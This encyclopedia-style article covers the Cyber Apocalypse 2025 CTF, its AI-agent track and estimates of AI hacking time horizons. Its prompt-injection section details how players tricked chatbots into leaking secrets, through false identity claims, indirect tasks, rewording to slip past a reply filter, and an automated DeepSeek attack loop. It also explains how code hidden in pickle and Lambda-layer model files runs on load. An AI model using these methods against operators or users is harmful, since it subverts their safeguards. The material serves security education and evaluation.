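# Hack The Box Cyber Apocalypse CTF 2025 and its AI agent participants

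## The competition and its AI challenges

Cyber Apocalypse 2025 was a five-day online hacking competition that Hack The Box, a cybersecurity training company, ran from 21 to 26 March 2025. More than 8,000 teams signed up. Nine of the puzzles concerned AI. In five, players had to talk a chatbot into breaking its instructions, and the other four dealt with machine-learning models. Four AI agents competed on the same scoreboard as people, and the best finished 859th.

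The contest was a capture the flag (CTF) competition. Each puzzle, called a challenge, hides at least one secret string of text, called a flag. To find a flag, a team might have to decrypt a message, work out what a compiled program does, or break into a website that the organizers have deliberately left vulnerable. Teams earn points by submitting the correct flag, and nobody has to judge how they found it.

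Cyber Apocalypse used the "jeopardy" format, named after the American quiz show. The organizers post a board of challenges sorted by category, and teams attempt them in any order without attacking one another. Anthropic, which has entered its models in several hacking contests, cites the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition as a different type, in which the organizers attack the contestants' systems live. A fixed board makes it easier to compare people with machines because every team faces the same puzzles and the same automatic check.

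Hack The Box sells subscriptions to courses and practice labs where users learn to break into computer systems, and it runs competitions for the public and for businesses. It also has a commercial interest in contests between people and AI. Hack The Box's *AI vs Human* (2025), an article about an earlier contest, promoted a course on attacking AI systems that the company had launched with Google, and offered the company's platform as a place to test AI agents. By December 2025 the company had a product for such testing, AI Range, which according to SiliconANGLE (2025) evaluates agents and human operators side by side.

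An AI agent is a language model that can run commands and use tools over many steps with little or no human help. The model itself only produces text. The software around it, called a harness, gives it tools and instructions, runs the commands it writes, returns the results to the model, and repeats the process.

Palisade Research studies how well AI systems can hack. One of its researchers built *LLM Agent Honeypot*, a set of deliberately vulnerable servers meant to catch AI agents that hack autonomously. In *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation*, Petrov and Volkov (2025) describe how Palisade hosted an "AI track" at Cyber Apocalypse, which let declared AI teams enter and be ranked alongside human teams. They invited the AI teams from a smaller contest held a week earlier. Two teams accepted and ran the four agents between them.

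### Entry, prizes and turnout

Entry was free, and teams could have up to 20 members. On its event page, *Cyber Apocalypse 2025*, Hack The Box valued the prizes at more than $95,000, assuming full teams of 20. Most of that value was in subscriptions to its own courses and labs. The cash prizes were $2,674 for the winners and $1,337 for the runners-up.

The rules forbade attacking the contest's infrastructure or other teams, brute-forcing flags, trading flags or hints, and playing for more than one team. They also barred anything that might overload the challenges, such as automated tools running many threads. Hack The Box listed no rule about AI assistance, and the event page did not mention an AI track. Hack The Box was stricter in a business contest in May 2026, where it allowed AI as a "co-pilot" but put fully or partly autonomous solving out of scope.

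Petrov and Volkov count 8,129 registered teams with 18,369 players, a little over two players per team. The previous year's edition drew 5,730 teams and close to 13,000 people, according to *Cyber Apocalypse 2024 event recap* (panawesome, 2024). Registration was free, and only 3,994 of the 2025 teams, just under half, solved at least one challenge. A competitor's percentile ranking therefore depends on whether it is calculated among all registered teams or only these active ones.

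The event page advertised "40+" challenges in seven categories: web, cryptography, reverse engineering, forensics, hardware, coding and "pwn", the players' word for taking over a running program by exploiting its bugs. *CAI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025), a paper by the developers of one of the competing agents, reports a larger contest, with 62 challenges in 11 categories. These had 77 flags in total because some challenges held several.

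None of the seven categories advertised on the event page was about AI. However, *Cyber Apocalypse 2025 CTF* (2025), an account by the student team SuKMaDhe, lists AI and machine learning among the categories players faced, along with blockchain, secure coding and open-source intelligence (finding things out from public information). The team's list has eleven categories if AI and machine learning are counted separately, but it omits hardware.

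### The prompt-injection challenges

Five challenges were based on prompt injection, writing text that makes a language model ignore its operator's instructions. The attack is possible because a chatbot receives the operator's instructions and the user's message as one run of text, with no reliable separation between them. In each challenge, the player chatted with a character from the contest's fantasy story, played by a language model that had been instructed to withhold something. *HackTheBox Cyber Apocalypse 2025*, a write-up by a player whose team came 115th, covers all five.

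In Lunar Orb, the model had the route to a temple and was supposed to reveal it only in return for a secret chant. The player did not know the chant and told the model that someone had already recited it. The model had no way to check this claim, but accepted it in place of the chant and revealed the route.

Cursed GateKeeper relied on the same weakness but added a decoy. The model had been given two chants, a false one for honest visitors and a genuine one for followers of Malakar, the story's villain. A player who asked plainly therefore got a well-formed but wrong answer. The team NØCTIS (2025), in *Cursed GateKeeper*, tried a message that posed as a system command and another that told the model to ignore its earlier instructions. Both failed, but an unsupported claim to serve Malakar worked. Ch1maera, in *Cursed GateKeeper*, needed only one message. The operator's rule made the answer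 depend on who was asking, and the only evidence of the user's identity was the user's own claim.

Mirror Witch took more work. The model had to keep the names of four "forbidden places" secret, and the flag consisted of all four in a set order. The model talked freely about permitted places, so the player asked it to describe them by comparison with the forbidden ones, and the descriptions included the names. The replies were short, and some broke off before reaching the name the player wanted. *Prompt Injection*, another player's notes, reports success by having the model summarize its own instructions as computer code. Both methods gave the model a task that looked harmless but that it could do well only by using the secret. A model told not to disclose something may still reveal it in the course of another task.

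Elixir Emporium added a filter to the replies. A spirit kept a potion shop, and players had to learn the name of the wizard who owned it. When a player from the 115th-placed team impersonated the wizard and demanded the name, the spirit gave it, but the filter replaced it with a row of asterisks. More persuasion would not have helped at that point, because the spirit was already giving the name.

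The player then asked for clues to the name instead of the name itself, starting with which potion began with the same letter as the wizard's name. The model picked a potion with the wrong initial, but nothing in its reply was blanked out, so the player kept trying this approach. The player next had the model spell out the first name using words from the potions on the shelf, with the relevant letters picked out, and nothing in that reply matched the blocked string. The surname came as two halves, each tied to a different potion, and the player joined them. *HTB Cyber Apocalypse CTF 2025 Writeup* describes a second player's shorter method, which was to have the model change one letter of the name before printing it. A filter of this kind recognizes a particular sequence of characters, and a language model is very good at putting the same information in other forms on request.

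In Embassy, the model played an official who ruled on requests to enter a group of floating islands and replied only "granted" or "denied". In the other puzzles, a refusal usually gave the player something to work with, such as a list of permitted places or the stock of a shop, but a denial in Embassy didn't show how close the attempt had come to succeeding. The player from the 115th-placed team found this the hardest of the five. After many failures, the player got through by inventing a rule about how the system treated certain requests and claiming that the message fell under it.

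The second player automated the search with a script, published in *HTB Cyber Apocalypse CTF 2025 Writeup*. It prompted DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, for an attack text, submitted the text, read the verdict, and after each denial instructed DeepSeek to try a different strategy. After ten attempts it began a new conversation. One successful text imitated an emergency protocol and included a piece of program code that returned the desired verdict. The script also shows that the server returned the flag together with a favorable verdict. Because other software acted on the Embassy model's decision, keeping secrets out of that model's instructions would not have prevented the attack.

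Hack The Box published official write-ups after the event, but players' own pages disagree on how difficult the five AI challenges were. *Prompt Injection* marks all five "Easy", while NØCTIS lists Cursed GateKeeper as "Medium". The labels are a poor guide to difficulty, since the player behind *Prompt Injection* failed to solve either Elixir Emporium or Embassy. The player from the 115th-placed team had never tried prompt injection before, but solved all five alone and put the team among the first 64 to do so. Other teams may have finished later, so 64 is a minimum. Solving all five still seems to have been uncommon among the nearly 4,000 active teams, even though newcomers could manage it.

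### The machine-learning challenges

The other four AI puzzles were Enchanted Weights, Crystal Corruption, Malakar's Deception and Reverse Prompt. The first three hid a flag, or malicious code containing one, inside a model file. A trained model consists mainly of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and developers share models by saving those numbers to a file. Several common file formats can also carry instructions that the computer will execute.

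PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library, has long saved models with pickle, Python's standard tool for storing objects. A pickle file contains steps for rebuilding an object, which the loading program carries out in order. Some steps call a function with values supplied in the file. Whoever made the file chooses the function, and can choose one that runs text as Python code. Code hidden in the file then runs as the file loads, before anyone uses the model.

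The Crystal Corruption challenge gave players a file named after a standard image-recognition network. The write-up *Crystal Corruption* reports that loading the file produced a series of messages, the last of which announced that an attacker had compromised the machine. The attack was only simulated, but the code really ran, in two stages. First, the file's pickle instructions started a small program that waited for PyTorch to rebuild a block of weights. That program then read the three lowest-order bits of each weight, joined them into text and ran the text as a second program. In the usual 32-bit format, changing those three bits moves a weight by less than one part in a million, so the tampering would hardly affect the model's performance.

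The second program printed the messages and stored the flag in a variable that it never displayed, so loading the file was not enough to solve the challenge. The player replaced Python's pickle loader with a modified copy that printed the hidden code before running it, and found the flag in that code.

Malakar's Deception used TensorFlow, another machine-learning library, and hid code instead in a "Lambda layer", a processing step that the model's author defines in Python. *TensorFlow H5 model with Lambda Layers containing malicious code*, from JFrog, explains that one older TensorFlow file format stores such a layer as compiled Python code, and that malicious instructions in it run when someone loads the model. In *HTB Cyber Apocalypse CTF 2025 Writeup*, a player extracted the code from the layer and decoded it without running it. Some characters of the flag were garbled, but the legible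 ones spelled most of the phrase "keras layer injection" (Keras is TensorFlow's toolkit for building models), and the player guessed the rest. TensorFlow's developers do not regard a model's ability to run code as a bug. *TensorFlow Remote Code Execution with Malicious Model* relays their security policy that models are programs and that users should not load untrusted ones.

Criminals use the same trick. Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* describes PyTorch files that the security company found on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models. The files downloaded remote-control malware when a user loaded them, and two were 495 bytes, far too small to hold a useful model. PyTorch now loads files in a safer way by default, but according to *AI Security Research*, an individual's demonstration on Hugging Face, much existing code turns this off.

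The same player solved Reverse Prompt with vec2text, a tool that reconstructs text from its embedding, the list of numbers a model uses to represent it. The reconstruction was imperfect, so the player had to guess the final passphrase from it.

### Attacking AI and competing as AI

The target in all of these puzzles was an AI model or a file containing one, and the attackers in the write-ups were people, including the player who used DeepSeek to attack the model in Embassy. The AI track was instead defined by who was playing. Its four AI agents faced all 62 challenges, most of which had nothing to do with AI. Hack The Box listed no rule against getting help from AI, so a "human team" in the results is one that did not declare itself an AI team, though it may still have used AI.

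No published account shows any of the four agents attempting the AI puzzles. Petrov and Volkov give each agent's total without a breakdown by category, and Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues do the same for their own agent, CAI. The other three, which Palisade ran, may not have got far with these puzzles, because about two-thirds of the competition's challenges required interacting with an external machine, and Petrov and Volkov say Palisade's harness was not built for that. At least one of the AI puzzles, Embassy, ran on a remote server. CAI may have tried the chatbots and even beaten some, but its total doesn't show whether it did. Without breakdowns by category, the agents' scores are no evidence of how well AI systems attack one another.

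## How the AI agents ranked

### The pilot contest

A week before Cyber Apocalypse, Hack The Box and Palisade tried out the AI track in AI vs. Humans, a smaller 48-hour contest held from 14 to 16 March 2025. CTFtime, a site that lists hacking competitions, gives the contest's prize pool as $7,500. The 20 challenges covered only cryptography and reverse engineering, and ranged from "Very Easy" to "Medium". Players could solve all of them on their own computers, which, according to The Decoder's *AI agents outperform human teams in hacking competitions*, made them accessible to agents with technical limitations.

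Petrov and Volkov list seven AI agents. Four of them solved 19 of the 20 challenges, and the best placed 20th of 403 teams. Hack The Box counts eight AI teams, five of which solved 19 challenges and a sixth 18. Anthropic, which entered its model Claude, also counts eight. The counts would agree if Petrov and Volkov's list is missing one agent that solved 19 challenges.

CAI ranked highest among the AI agents, solving 19 of the 20 challenges. It could not have placed above 20th without a perfect score, because 19 human teams solved all 20. Teams with equal points were ranked by speed. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues report that CAI found its last flag 30 minutes before the next AI team and won a $750 prize for it. Claude also solved 19 challenges but came 30th, partly because the researcher launching it was moving into a new apartment and started it 32 minutes late. Anthropic calculates that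 Claude would have come 22nd and beaten every other AI team if it had started on time. The order of the leading agents is therefore weak evidence of which was better at hacking.

All of the AI teams failed the same challenge, which was also the hardest for people. Only about 14% of the roughly 150 human teams, or about 21, solved it, so nearly all of those teams must have solved everything else as well.

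Hack The Box suggested two reasons why the agents failed but had not confirmed either. The puzzle may have required players to inspect a program's memory while it ran, or its code may have been too heavily scrambled. The first explanation depends on AI agents being able to read code but not run it, which is wrong for at least some of the entrants, since running Linux commands is CAI's most basic function.

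### Results at Cyber Apocalypse

Cyber Apocalypse was a harder test, with more challenges, more categories and many more teams. Petrov and Volkov give the results of the four agents that entered. The percentages below are each agent's rank divided by the number of registered teams and, separately, by the number of active teams.

| Agent | Run by | Challenges solved (of 62) | Final rank | Position among 8,129 registered teams | Position among 3,994 active teams |
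|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAI | Alias Robotics | 20 | 859 | top 10.6% | top 21.5% |
| Claude Code | Palisade | 5 | 2,496 | top 30.7% | top 62.5% |
| Aider | Palisade | 3 | 2,953 | top 36.3% | top 73.9% |
| React&Plan | Palisade | 2 | 3,199 | top 39.4% | top 80.1% |

CAI, from the Spanish firm Alias Robotics, was the only entrant from outside Palisade.

The two percentage columns differ so much because 4,135 of the registered teams solved nothing. An agent that solved one easy challenge would therefore have beaten half of the registered teams. React&Plan solved two and finished ahead of about 61% of registered teams, but it was in the bottom fifth of active teams. All three of Palisade's agents finished in the lower half of active teams.

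Petrov and Volkov changed which of these figures they emphasized. The first version of their paper put the AI teams in the top 13% at the pilot and the top 21% at Cyber Apocalypse. The second version, posted a day later, put them in the top 5% and top 10%. The ranks were the same in both, but the first version compared them with the number of active teams and the second with the number of registered teams. Twentieth place at the pilot was in the top 13% of roughly 150 active teams and the top 5% of 403 registered ones. At Cyber Apocalypse, the top 10% of registered teams ended at 812th place, so CAI just missed it. Both versions also presented the best agent's result as that of the AI teams in general.

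The Decoder reported both percentages for CAI, but also repeated Palisade's claim that the best AI system outperformed about 90% of human teams. That claim holds only if the count includes teams that solved nothing. The percentage among active teams is a better guide to how CAI compared with people who tried, although it may still overstate the agent's performance. A team counted as active if it solved one challenge, and some of the teams ranked below CAI may have played for an hour and left.

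### CAI's three-hour run

CAI (Cybersecurity AI) is an open-source harness that took its makers about 500 hours to build, according to The Decoder. Users can run one general-purpose agent or combine several with different instructions, such as one for attacking systems and another for defending them. The agents can hand tasks to one another and use tools to run commands, search the web and edit code. A person can interrupt them at any point with a keystroke.

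The developers' accounts differ on which language model CAI used. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared seven models on 23 practice challenges, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved the most, 19. They say they used it in their later experiments, which included both contests. In the December paper *Cybersecurity AI*, Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano and colleagues (2025) credited CAI's results across five contests that year, including Cyber Apocalypse, to alias1, a model that Alias Robotics sells by subscription. The earlier paper is probably more reliable on this point because it was written within weeks of the contest.

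After three hours at Cyber Apocalypse, CAI was in 22nd place, with 30 of the 77 flags and 19,275 points. Its makers then switched it off, and 837 teams overtook it over the following days. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues wrote in December that CAI had competed for three of the 72 hours available, but the dates on CTFtime show that the contest lasted about 120 hours, so CAI ran for only 2.5% of it.

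CAI's final rank therefore probably understates what it could do, since more time could only have added points. The student team SuKMaDhe reports in *Cyber Apocalypse 2025 CTF* that it came 487th with 27,100 points. CAI had been finding ten flags an hour, and at their average value it would have needed about 12 more to match that score.

However, CAI would not have kept up that pace if it had already taken the easiest flags. In an earlier week of tests on Hack The Box's training platform, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues compared CAI with the fastest person to solve each exercise. CAI was quicker on 15 of 18 short challenges, but on only one of 11 "machines", whole computers that a player must break into in several stages. The developers concluded that the language models might not yet handle long-term planning well. They also noted that people compete much harder for record times on machines,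 which makes those records harder to beat.

CAI's performance at a later contest on industrial control systems gives some idea of how a longer run might have gone. It ran for 24 of the 48 hours and was leading after seven to eight, but it stopped scoring after about 20, with two challenges it could not solve, and finished sixth. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also describe reworking CAI late in 2025 so that it could recover from errors and keep its progress over long sessions. The March version may not have been able to run for five days without trouble.

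The early rank has the opposite problem, because three hours into the contest the scoreboard mostly reflected which teams had started on time and attempted many puzzles at once. Cyber Apocalypse began at 13:00 UTC on a Friday, which was nine in the morning in New York and ten in the evening in Tokyo. Many players would have been at work, in class or on their way to bed, and with five days to play they had little reason to hurry. CAI also had an advantage over a typical team of two or three people, because its makers could run several copies at once. In the tests on the training platform, a single researcher had supervised copies working on different exercises.

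The claim by Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues that CAI outperformed 99.7% of teams at its peak is misleading. The figure comes from dividing CAI's peak rank, 22nd, by all 8,129 registered teams. It therefore counts CAI as having beaten teams that had not yet started and the 4,135 teams that never solved anything.

The developers also present the run as evidence of rapid improvement, since CAI found 19 flags in the first three hours of the pilot and 30 in the first three hours of Cyber Apocalypse a week later. But the pilot had only 20 flags, one per challenge, while some Cyber Apocalypse challenges had several. The number of challenges CAI solved rose from 19 to 20. The challenges were also different, so it is unclear how much of the increase came from improvements in CAI.

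A full run would probably have left CAI somewhere between 22nd and 859th. The published results do not narrow this down much further.

### Why Palisade's agents scored so low

Palisade's three agents were simpler. Claude Code is Anthropic's coding agent, and Aider is an open-source coding assistant. React&Plan is a basic design in which a model makes a plan and then alternates between reasoning and running commands. Hack The Box notes that in January 2025 Palisade reported solving 95% of a set of easier, high-school-level CTF puzzles with a straightforward prompting strategy.

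The main obstacle at Cyber Apocalypse was that two-thirds of the challenges required connecting to an external machine, which Palisade's harness was not built to do. In these challenges, the flag is on a server. A player can often download a copy of the vulnerable program and find the bug locally, but must then connect to the server and exploit the bug there to read the flag. An agent that cannot manage the connection may do all the analysis correctly and still score nothing. The pilot had no such challenges, so this weakness did not matter there.

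About 20 of the 62 challenges could be solved without a server. Claude Code solved five, around a quarter of those, and React&Plan solved two, around a tenth. Both agents left most of these challenges unsolved, so the lack of a server connection cannot fully explain their low scores. The challenges were probably harder than those in the pilot, and the agents may have had other weaknesses.

CAI almost certainly solved some of the server-based challenges, since otherwise its 20 solves would have to include nearly every offline puzzle in the contest. It had tools for scanning networks and connecting to other computers. If it was using Claude 3.7 Sonnet, as its makers' first paper indicates, then both it and Palisade's Claude Code agent ran on Anthropic models, yet CAI solved four times as many challenges. Much of that gap must come from the software around the model. Anyone judging by Palisade's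 three scores alone would therefore have badly underestimated what the underlying models could do in March 2025.

### How autonomous the agents were

Petrov and Volkov call the agents fully autonomous, but Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, who made CAI, write that it ran in a "mostly autonomous setup, with minimal human supervision" in the pilot. They do not describe what the supervisor did or say whether humans were involved in CAI's Cyber Apocalypse run.

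Even light supervision could have affected the score. The same paper reports that human intervention at strategic points significantly improved CAI's success rate in tests, particularly on complex challenges in cryptography and reverse engineering, the two categories in the pilot. A single sentence telling an agent to abandon a bad idea and try something else can determine whether it finds the flag.

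In June 2025, CAI's lead author took up the question in *Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025), a separate paper with the same main title as the December one. It sets out a scale of autonomy from Level 0 to Level 5, modeled on the levels used for self-driving cars. A Level 3 system can carry out a complete attack in well-defined situations but needs a person for unusual cases. Level 4 systems aim to handle a whole security assessment with minimal intervention, under human oversight. Level 5 requires no human, and no system has reached it. Mayoral-Vilches described Level 4 as the goal for CAI and called the system "semi-autonomous" in practice, because complex situations still required human insight. He also criticized a competitor, XBOW, for advertising its product as "fully autonomous" when staff checked its findings before submitting them. By his standard, Petrov and Volkov's description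 does not fit CAI.

Other entrants have also used "autonomous" loosely. In November 2025 Hack The Box held Neurogrid, a contest for AI agents only. One competitor, 0ca (2025), reports in *Neurogrid CTF* that an autonomous agent found 38 of 45 flags "without any manual intervention". But 0ca also describes watching for when the agents stopped, and encouraging them to try new approaches when they gave up. 0ca solved none of the puzzles by hand, which is what many competitors seem to mean by autonomy. However, solving a hard puzzle includes persisting after a failure, and the agents relied on a person for some of that.

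Claude's run in the pilot is a clearer example of an agent working alone. Anthropic had given the model tools to read the challenge files and submit flags itself, and the researcher started the script and then went back to moving boxes. Claude solved 19 challenges this way, so an agent could reach that score without human guidance, regardless of any help CAI received. No run in Cyber Apocalypse is as well documented.

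The human teams are also hard to classify, since they may have used AI. Mixed teams had become common by 2026. Help Net Security's *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* reports that agents appeared in 17 of the top 25 teams at another Hack The Box contest that year, mostly alongside strong human players.

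## What Palisade Research inferred from the results

In their May 2025 paper, Petrov and Volkov concluded from the contests that AI agents could "reliably" solve hacking challenges that took the median human participant an hour or less. They also concluded that open competitions can bring out abilities that safety organizations miss when they test AI models in-house.

The one-hour figure is based on the 50% time horizon, a measure that the research nonprofit METR introduced in March 2025 for software tasks.

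### How a 50% time horizon works

An AI's 50% time horizon is the time humans need to complete tasks at which the AI has a 50% success rate. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) proposed this measure to express AI ability in units that people understand. A benchmark score of 60% means little to anyone who hasn't seen the questions, but most people have some idea of what a professional can do in an hour.

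METR first timed skilled professionals on most of its 170 tasks, which ranged from one second to 30 hours of work. For each task, it took the geometric mean of the times of those who succeeded, because one very slow attempt distorts that less than an ordinary average. AI agents then tried each task about eight times, and METR counted each run as a success or a failure.

The next step is to fit a curve to these results. AI agents usually do worse on tasks that take people longer, and METR describes the decline with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that always stays between 0 and 1:

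p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here p is the probability that the agent succeeds, t is the time the task takes a human, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The agent's time horizon, h, is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. When t equals h, the exponent is zero, so p is one half. A computer searches for the values of h and β that best match the recorded successes and failures. Because the formula uses the logarithm of time, going from 10 minutes to 20 adds as much difficulty as going from 10 hours to 20.

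Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent has a horizon of 60 minutes and a slope of 1 per doubling. A 15-minute task is two halvings below the horizon, so the agent's chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−2)), or about 88%. A four-hour task is two doublings above it, and the chance drops to about 12%.

The hour in a one-hour horizon refers only to the human's time. An agent with that horizon may finish a task that takes a human an hour in five minutes, or work on it all night and fail.

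### The one-hour estimate

METR recruited people to work through its tasks, while Palisade used existing records from a contest with thousands of teams. Petrov and Volkov measured a team's time on a challenge from first accessing it to submitting the flag. They then fitted METR's curve to data on which challenges AI had solved.

The pilot contest could not have produced a useful estimate, because locating the curve's 50% point requires a good number of failures as well as successes, and the leading agents failed only one of the 20 puzzles. METR later had the same trouble with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because the model solved some of the hardest tasks in METR's collection. The newsletter Understanding AI reports that METR's confidence interval for that model was 5 to 66 hours. Cyber Apocalypse produced many more failures, as even the best agent left 42 of the 62 challenges unsolved.

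According to The Decoder, Palisade's chart puts the 50% point at 1.3 hours, or about 78 minutes. "Reliably" is too strong, because an agent at its 50% horizon fails as often as it succeeds. Kwa and colleagues found that horizons for 80% success were four to six times shorter. If that ratio also held at Cyber Apocalypse, the agents' 80% horizon would have been about 13 to 20 minutes.

The paper is also inconsistent about whose time it measured. Its abstract refers to a median participant, but the human times in the chart are medians among the top 1% of teams, which is about 81 of the registered teams or 40 of the active ones. A typical participant would presumably need longer than these teams to solve the same challenge, so an AI that could match 78 minutes of their work should have a horizon of more than 78 minutes relative to a median participant. The abstract instead gives one hour, which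 may just be 78 minutes (1.3 hours) rounded and attributed to the wrong group.

### Errors in the human and AI results

The timing method probably makes the horizon too long because it counts time when players sleep, go to work, or try other challenges. A team that opened a challenge on Friday evening and solved it on Saturday morning might have worked on it for only 40 minutes. The time axis of Palisade's chart extends to 40 hours, so some of the longer times probably include a night's sleep. Large teams' times may be especially inflated if they opened every challenge at the start and came back to most of them later.

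Other features of the contest would have shortened the recorded times. Teams that gave up have no solving time, so the times for a hard challenge come only from teams good enough to finish it. METR's data has the same problem, since only 286 of its 558 human attempts at the longer tasks succeeded. Restricting the comparison to the top 1% of teams reduces this bias somewhat, because the same strong teams probably solved most of the challenges. But several members of a team could work on one challenge together, so an hour of recorded time might represent three or four hours of labor. Some human teams may also have used AI.

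The AI results are probably too low. Palisade's chart marks each challenge as one that "AI" could or could not solve, without naming the agent. CAI almost certainly accounts for most of the successes, but it ran for only three hours, and the chart doesn't distinguish challenges it never reached from those it tried and failed. With more time, CAI would have solved some of these challenges, which would have lengthened the horizon.

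The fit also rests on little data. METR ran each agent about eight times on each of 170 tasks, while Palisade had 62 challenges and a single contest. Kwa and colleagues warn that tasks that take humans the same time vary widely in how hard they are for AI, so the researchers are more confident in the trend over time than in any one model's horizon.

An independent estimate from the same year shows how much the answer depends on such choices. *AI task length horizons in offensive cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) applied METR's method to five sets of hacking and command-line tasks. It found that the best models of mid-2025 had a horizon of six minutes, less than a tenth of Palisade's figure, even though they were newer than the models available in March.

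Peters tested the models under much tighter limits than a contest would impose. Each model had one attempt per task and at most 25 tool calls, such as running a command. For the hardest puzzles, he used the first team's solve time in the original competition as the human time. The other human times were mostly estimates made with AI help, which Peters, a software engineer, says he relied on heavily for the longer tasks.

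A difference in who was timed could by itself explain a gap of this size. In one METR experiment, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers to fix software problems. The maintainers already knew the code, much as experienced CTF players know the standard tricks.

The gap in minutes may also exaggerate the gap in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalyzed METR's data without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They found that difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes, so improving from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than improving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The tasks were in software, but if hacking follows the same pattern, much of the gap between Peters's six minutes and Palisade's 78 reflects little extra difficulty.

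Some errors in Palisade's estimate make it too high and others make it too low, and it is hard to say which are larger. The estimate is credible as a rough magnitude, but it isn't precise enough to distinguish, say, one hour from two. The best agent could solve many puzzles that took strong teams tens of minutes, but few that took them most of a day.

### Whether open competitions find what in-house tests miss

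The second inference concerns elicitation, which means getting a model to perform as well as it can on a task. An evaluator might write better prompts, provide tools, or pick the best of several attempts. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) does this work in-house. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* cites research in which such techniques improved performance as much as using five to twenty times the training compute would have. An evaluator who does this work badly can therefore underestimate a capable model.

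Petrov and Volkov use the term "evals gap" for the difference between what models can do and what evaluations show, and they cite two earlier cases. Meta's CyberSecEval 2 benchmark includes tests of buffer overflows, in which an attacker feeds a program more data than it has set aside memory for. The original evaluation reported 5% success on these tests, and Google's Project Naptime later reached 100%. On InterCode-CTF, a set of puzzles for beginners, the score rose from 40% to 92% as later teams improved their methods.

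These cases are good evidence that the scores from a first evaluation can be far too low. They are weaker evidence for the value of competitions, because the later teams improved on the scores using fixed public benchmarks, with no contest or prize. Some of the improvement may also have come from newer models.

Cyber Apocalypse provides more direct support, since the one outside agent solved four times as many challenges as Palisade's best agent. But with more time, Palisade's staff could presumably have made their agents able to connect to servers. A fairer test would give both sides the same model, budget and challenges.

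Recruitment was a bigger problem. Palisade invited nine startups to compete, and none accepted. The pilot attracted five outside teams, but at Cyber Apocalypse the crowdsourced elicitation drew on only one company, Alias Robotics. An open contest can reveal only the abilities of the agents that people enter. Companies may not want to show competitors what a strong hacking agent can do, and they have little to gain from a public ranking if their agent is weak.

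Petrov and Volkov's remedy is the elicitation bounty, a prize for outside teams that get the most out of AI models on a given task. They present it as a cheap way to keep track of what AI can do, to complement in-house testing. The cost is harder to judge once the developers' time is counted. CAI's makers spent roughly 500 hours on it, so its $750 prize in the pilot works out at $1.50 an hour and can't have been their reason for building it. Palisade got the use of CAI cheaply because Alias Robotics had already paid for its development.

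Another pilot entrant, Imperturbable, spent 17 hours adjusting prompts for existing agents, according to The Decoder. A modest prize could plausibly pay for that much work. The pilot was too easy to show how much an entrant gained by working 500 hours instead of 17.

Cyber Apocalypse may not have tested bounties. Petrov and Volkov say the bounties for both contests totaled $7,500, but CTFtime lists the same amount as the prize pool for the pilot alone. If both figures are right, no bounty money was left for AI teams at the larger event. That might help explain why so few of them entered and why CAI's makers saw no reason to keep it running.

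Public contests have a clearer advantage as a source of human results. METR's study used a little over 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours, while a contest with nearly 4,000 active teams produces far more at almost no extra cost to the evaluator. Anthropic enters Claude in public competitions partly because it can compare the model with high school teams, university students and professionals on the same puzzles. But nobody observes how the contestants spend their time. METR's times are fewer but better, so an evaluator could use a small set of them to correct the times estimated from a contest.

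### Estimates since March 2025

The one-hour figure applies to agents as of March 2025, and newer models have far exceeded it. In *Extending cyber task horizons*, Peters (2025) acknowledged that his first human completion times were weak and planned to pay a security expert for better ones. The project grew into Lyptus Research, an Australian nonprofit, which published a study in 2026 based on 291 tasks and the work of ten security professionals.

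The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours when the researchers let them process two million tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. With ten million tokens, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5. Horizons had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024.

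This trend offers a rough check on Palisade's estimate of 78 minutes. Both models came out in February 2026, and extending the trend backwards from three hours gives about 47 minutes for March 2025. That is reasonably close, given how differently the two studies timed people. It also suggests that Peters's estimate of six minutes was much too low.

AISI uses a stricter standard, the length of task at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* puts Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, at 16 minutes. In February 2026 the institute estimated that these task lengths had been doubling every 4.7 months since late 2024. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which it tested that spring, were well above that trend.

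By then AISI was running out of failures to measure, as Palisade had in the pilot. Its collection included only six tasks of eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that they still fail often enough for it to calculate a horizon, and it acknowledges that this understates what they can do. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) describes even its expanded set of software tasks as nearly saturated. The estimates also became more sensitive to the details of the calculation. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

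AISI also tests models on cyber ranges, simulated computer networks in which an attacker has to complete a long series of steps. One of them, The Last Ones, represents a small, weakly defended company and has 32 steps. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the range.

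A harder range, Zero Energy, remained unsolved only until December. It has stronger security controls, and its designers did not deliberately plant a way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both OpenAI models broke into the network in every completed run, without human help, while the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol never did. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing.

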